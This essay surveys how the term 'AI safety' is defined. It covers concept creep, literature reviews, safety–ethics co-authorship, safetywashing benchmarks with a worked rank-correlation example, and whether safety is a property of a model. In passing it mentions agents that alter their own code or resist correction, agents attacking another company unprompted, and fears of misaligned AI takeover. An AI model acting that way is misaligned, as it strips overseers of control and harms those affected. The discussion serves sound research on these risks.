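One argument for a narrower field is that its problems require different methods. A researcher needs loan records and some knowledge of discrimination law to find out whether a bank's model treats two groups of customers fairly, while finding out whether an agent is hiding a goal requires experiments on its training and activations. Somebody could be excellent at one of these jobs and unable to review a paper about the other.

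They can also argue that work on preventing rare disasters needs protection from being crowded out by more visible problems. A customer wrongly refused by a bank can complain, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims to complain about it. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the argument about existential risk from AI, yet agree that societies invest far too little in preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report, published before COVID-19, that warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Expert panels had been making specific recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them.

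Finally, the term "AI safety" becomes less informative as it covers more. If a company announces that 200 of its employees work on AI safety, they might be testing models for knowledge of biological weapons or removing insults from a chatbot's answers. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford. He complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by noting that nobody expects the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination and find a place for laid-off workers.

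These are good reasons for specialisation and for setting money aside, but they don't show that only one speciality should be called AI safety. Heart surgeons and psychiatrists both practise medicine without reviewing each other's papers, and a government can fund research on a rare disease without redefining medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but this doesn't follow from their definition, since two teams can belong to one field.

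Specialists also disagree about which catastrophe the narrower field would address. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected.

### How the word has spread

Fearnley and Habli describe the widening of "safety" as *concept creep*, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more cases. For example, in the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word then spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder behaviour, such as one-off or unintended acts.

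Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' concept of safety, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. A hiring system that puts applicants at a disadvantage because of their race may not injure anyone or damage anything, so calling it unsafe extends the word to a different kind of harm. Calling a chatbot unsafe because it makes its users anxious extends the word to less severe harm, since engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but not low spirits.

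They class existential risk as a sideways extension too, which makes it hard to argue that catastrophes were the field's original subject and that bias was added later and doesn't belong. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that both used the name "AI safety". One was made up of engineers with long experience of showing that autonomous systems are safe, and the other was a newer group concerned with AI that is smarter than people.

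A wider concept of AI safety encourages developers to consider how different harms interact. It can also improve *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to explain which meaning it is using. For example, the maker of a homework chatbot for teenagers might have to state that it has tested for dangerous advice but not for emotional dependence.

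Fearnley and Habli name three drawbacks of a wide field: it becomes overloaded, its factions quarrel, and there is more opportunity for misleading claims. They don't decide whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but they recommend that everyone be explicit about what they mean by safety, which would reduce at least the opportunity for misleading claims.

### What safety papers study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research to challenge the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk. They fear that this idea drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

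They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023, and added papers connected by citation to 11 influential works. This produced 2,783 papers, and they kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a need for safe AI as part of their motivation and offered lessons beyond one narrow application.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common was "undesirable behaviour". This group includes papers on agents that alter their own code or resist correction, as well as the few papers directly about existential risk.

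The search method favoured this result. It looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness to noise. It also left out online forums and most preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review is good evidence that a large body of practical safety research exists, but not of its share of the field.

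More recent figures from *Whose Safety?* (2026) suggest that the field's subject matter has changed quickly. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while robustness, defence, control of dangerous abilities and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Much of the field therefore now works on problems close to security. Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. The 2020 figures are unreliable, since they are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers. Even so, the near-disappearance of the most theoretical work gives some support to concerns about neglected problems.

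### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Safety and ethics researchers work together less often than they would by chance, but the best-known figure makes the gap look larger than it is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Classified by keyword, 44.6 per cent were purely about safety, 45.9 per cent purely about ethics and 9.5 per cent about both.

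They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. Among safety specialists' collaborations, 73.5 per cent are with other safety specialists, and the corresponding figure for ethics specialists is 68.2 per cent. So for every collaboration between the two groups, there are about 2.8 between two safety specialists and 2.1 between two ethics specialists. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1 per cent, so the reported figure counts only specialists. It leaves out anyone who works on both subjects, yet 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record of safety and ethics papers.

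The specialists collaborate mostly within their own community. If they had picked partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within it. The mixed group may look larger than it is, because one stray keyword from the other subject can put an author in it.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appear on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. But when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from the network's general shape, in which a few people write papers with many others. Co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read and use each other's work.

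### When a safety score measures only capability

A wide field needs a way to check whether a result is really about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. The paper compares safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) with 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

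First they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. This one score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Then they measured how closely the models' order by capability matched their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, the formula is:

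ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means adding up the results for all the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no overall relationship. Take five made-up models and two safety tests:

| Model | Rank by capability | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
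| Q | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test B they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer could probably do well on test A just by training a more capable model, but not on test B.

These are some of the real correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

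| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
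| Not giving in to the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general ability. The last row is negative because more capable models know more about everything, including weapons.

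The choice of formula can decide the result. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Suppose one model gives every answer with 50 per cent confidence and is right half the time, and another gives every answer with 90 per cent confidence and is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' tests of language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

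Ren and colleagues would define AI safety research as a set of goals that experiments can separate from general progress in AI. This definition would narrow the field, but its boundary would differ from the one that people worried about catastrophes usually draw. Most of the bias benchmarks meet the definition, while the benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for scalable oversight do not.

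The test has problems as a definition of the field. A chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients even if it improved only because it became more capable, and engineers have long counted reliability as part of safety. The field's boundary would also move with each generation of models, as Ren and colleagues accept. The test is more useful for checking companies' claims about their safety work. If a benchmark score rises with capability, a company shouldn't present the rise as an achievement of that work. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, though, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a low correlation.

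Later work on agents confirms that the benchmark and the formula both matter. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe, and 52.7 per cent are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. One measure of accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised.

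Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records. It is a small model, so it may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the tasks.

Other evidence suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability to make AI safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of agents' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an overview of agents' failures, reports that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. So safety researchers have separate work to do, even if half the benchmarks don't measure it.

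### Is safety a property of the model?

All these benchmarks score a model, but in their March 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarize the argument by comparing trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

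Making a model safer can't prevent every harm that involves AI. A fraudster may ask a chatbot for a polite letter that it would also write for an honest user, and the chatbot has no way to detect that the letter will go to a thousand pensioners. A bank that checks unusual transfers protects those pensioners whether the letter came from that chatbot, another model or a person. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as something that amplifies existing dangers, and they object to treating biological risk as a problem for alignment to solve. They would invest more in society's resilience. They also point to slow damage, such as the drop in visits to news sites when chatbots answer questions about the news. No single answer is unsafe, so a safer model would not prevent that drop.

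One reply is that some models are much more likely to carry out harmful tasks than others. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large score similarly on a difficult science test, at 46.7 and 44.0 per cent by their providers' figures. But when Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, where 1 means the agent completed none of the harmful work, the two models scored 0.78 and 0.24 respectively. The tasks were the same, so the difference presumably lies in the models or in the services that run them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where harmless and harmful requests look alike. It is weaker for agents that attack another company without being asked to, although even then the damage depends on what the agents can access.

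Another reply is that AI will change the world slowly. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the transformation to take decades, though he is glad that people research existential threats. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports this view with about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, for example to set insurance prices. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because of concerns about safety. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads fast, societies may not have time to build their defences. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face.

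The two camps agree on more than this suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint article, accepts that safety can't rely on model training alone. It recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and having independent auditors check developers.

Research on such measures belongs to AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition because it aims to reduce harm from AI. Stockpiling vaccines for any future pandemic falls outside the definition, even though the vaccines might save more lives in an AI-assisted attack than a better filter would.
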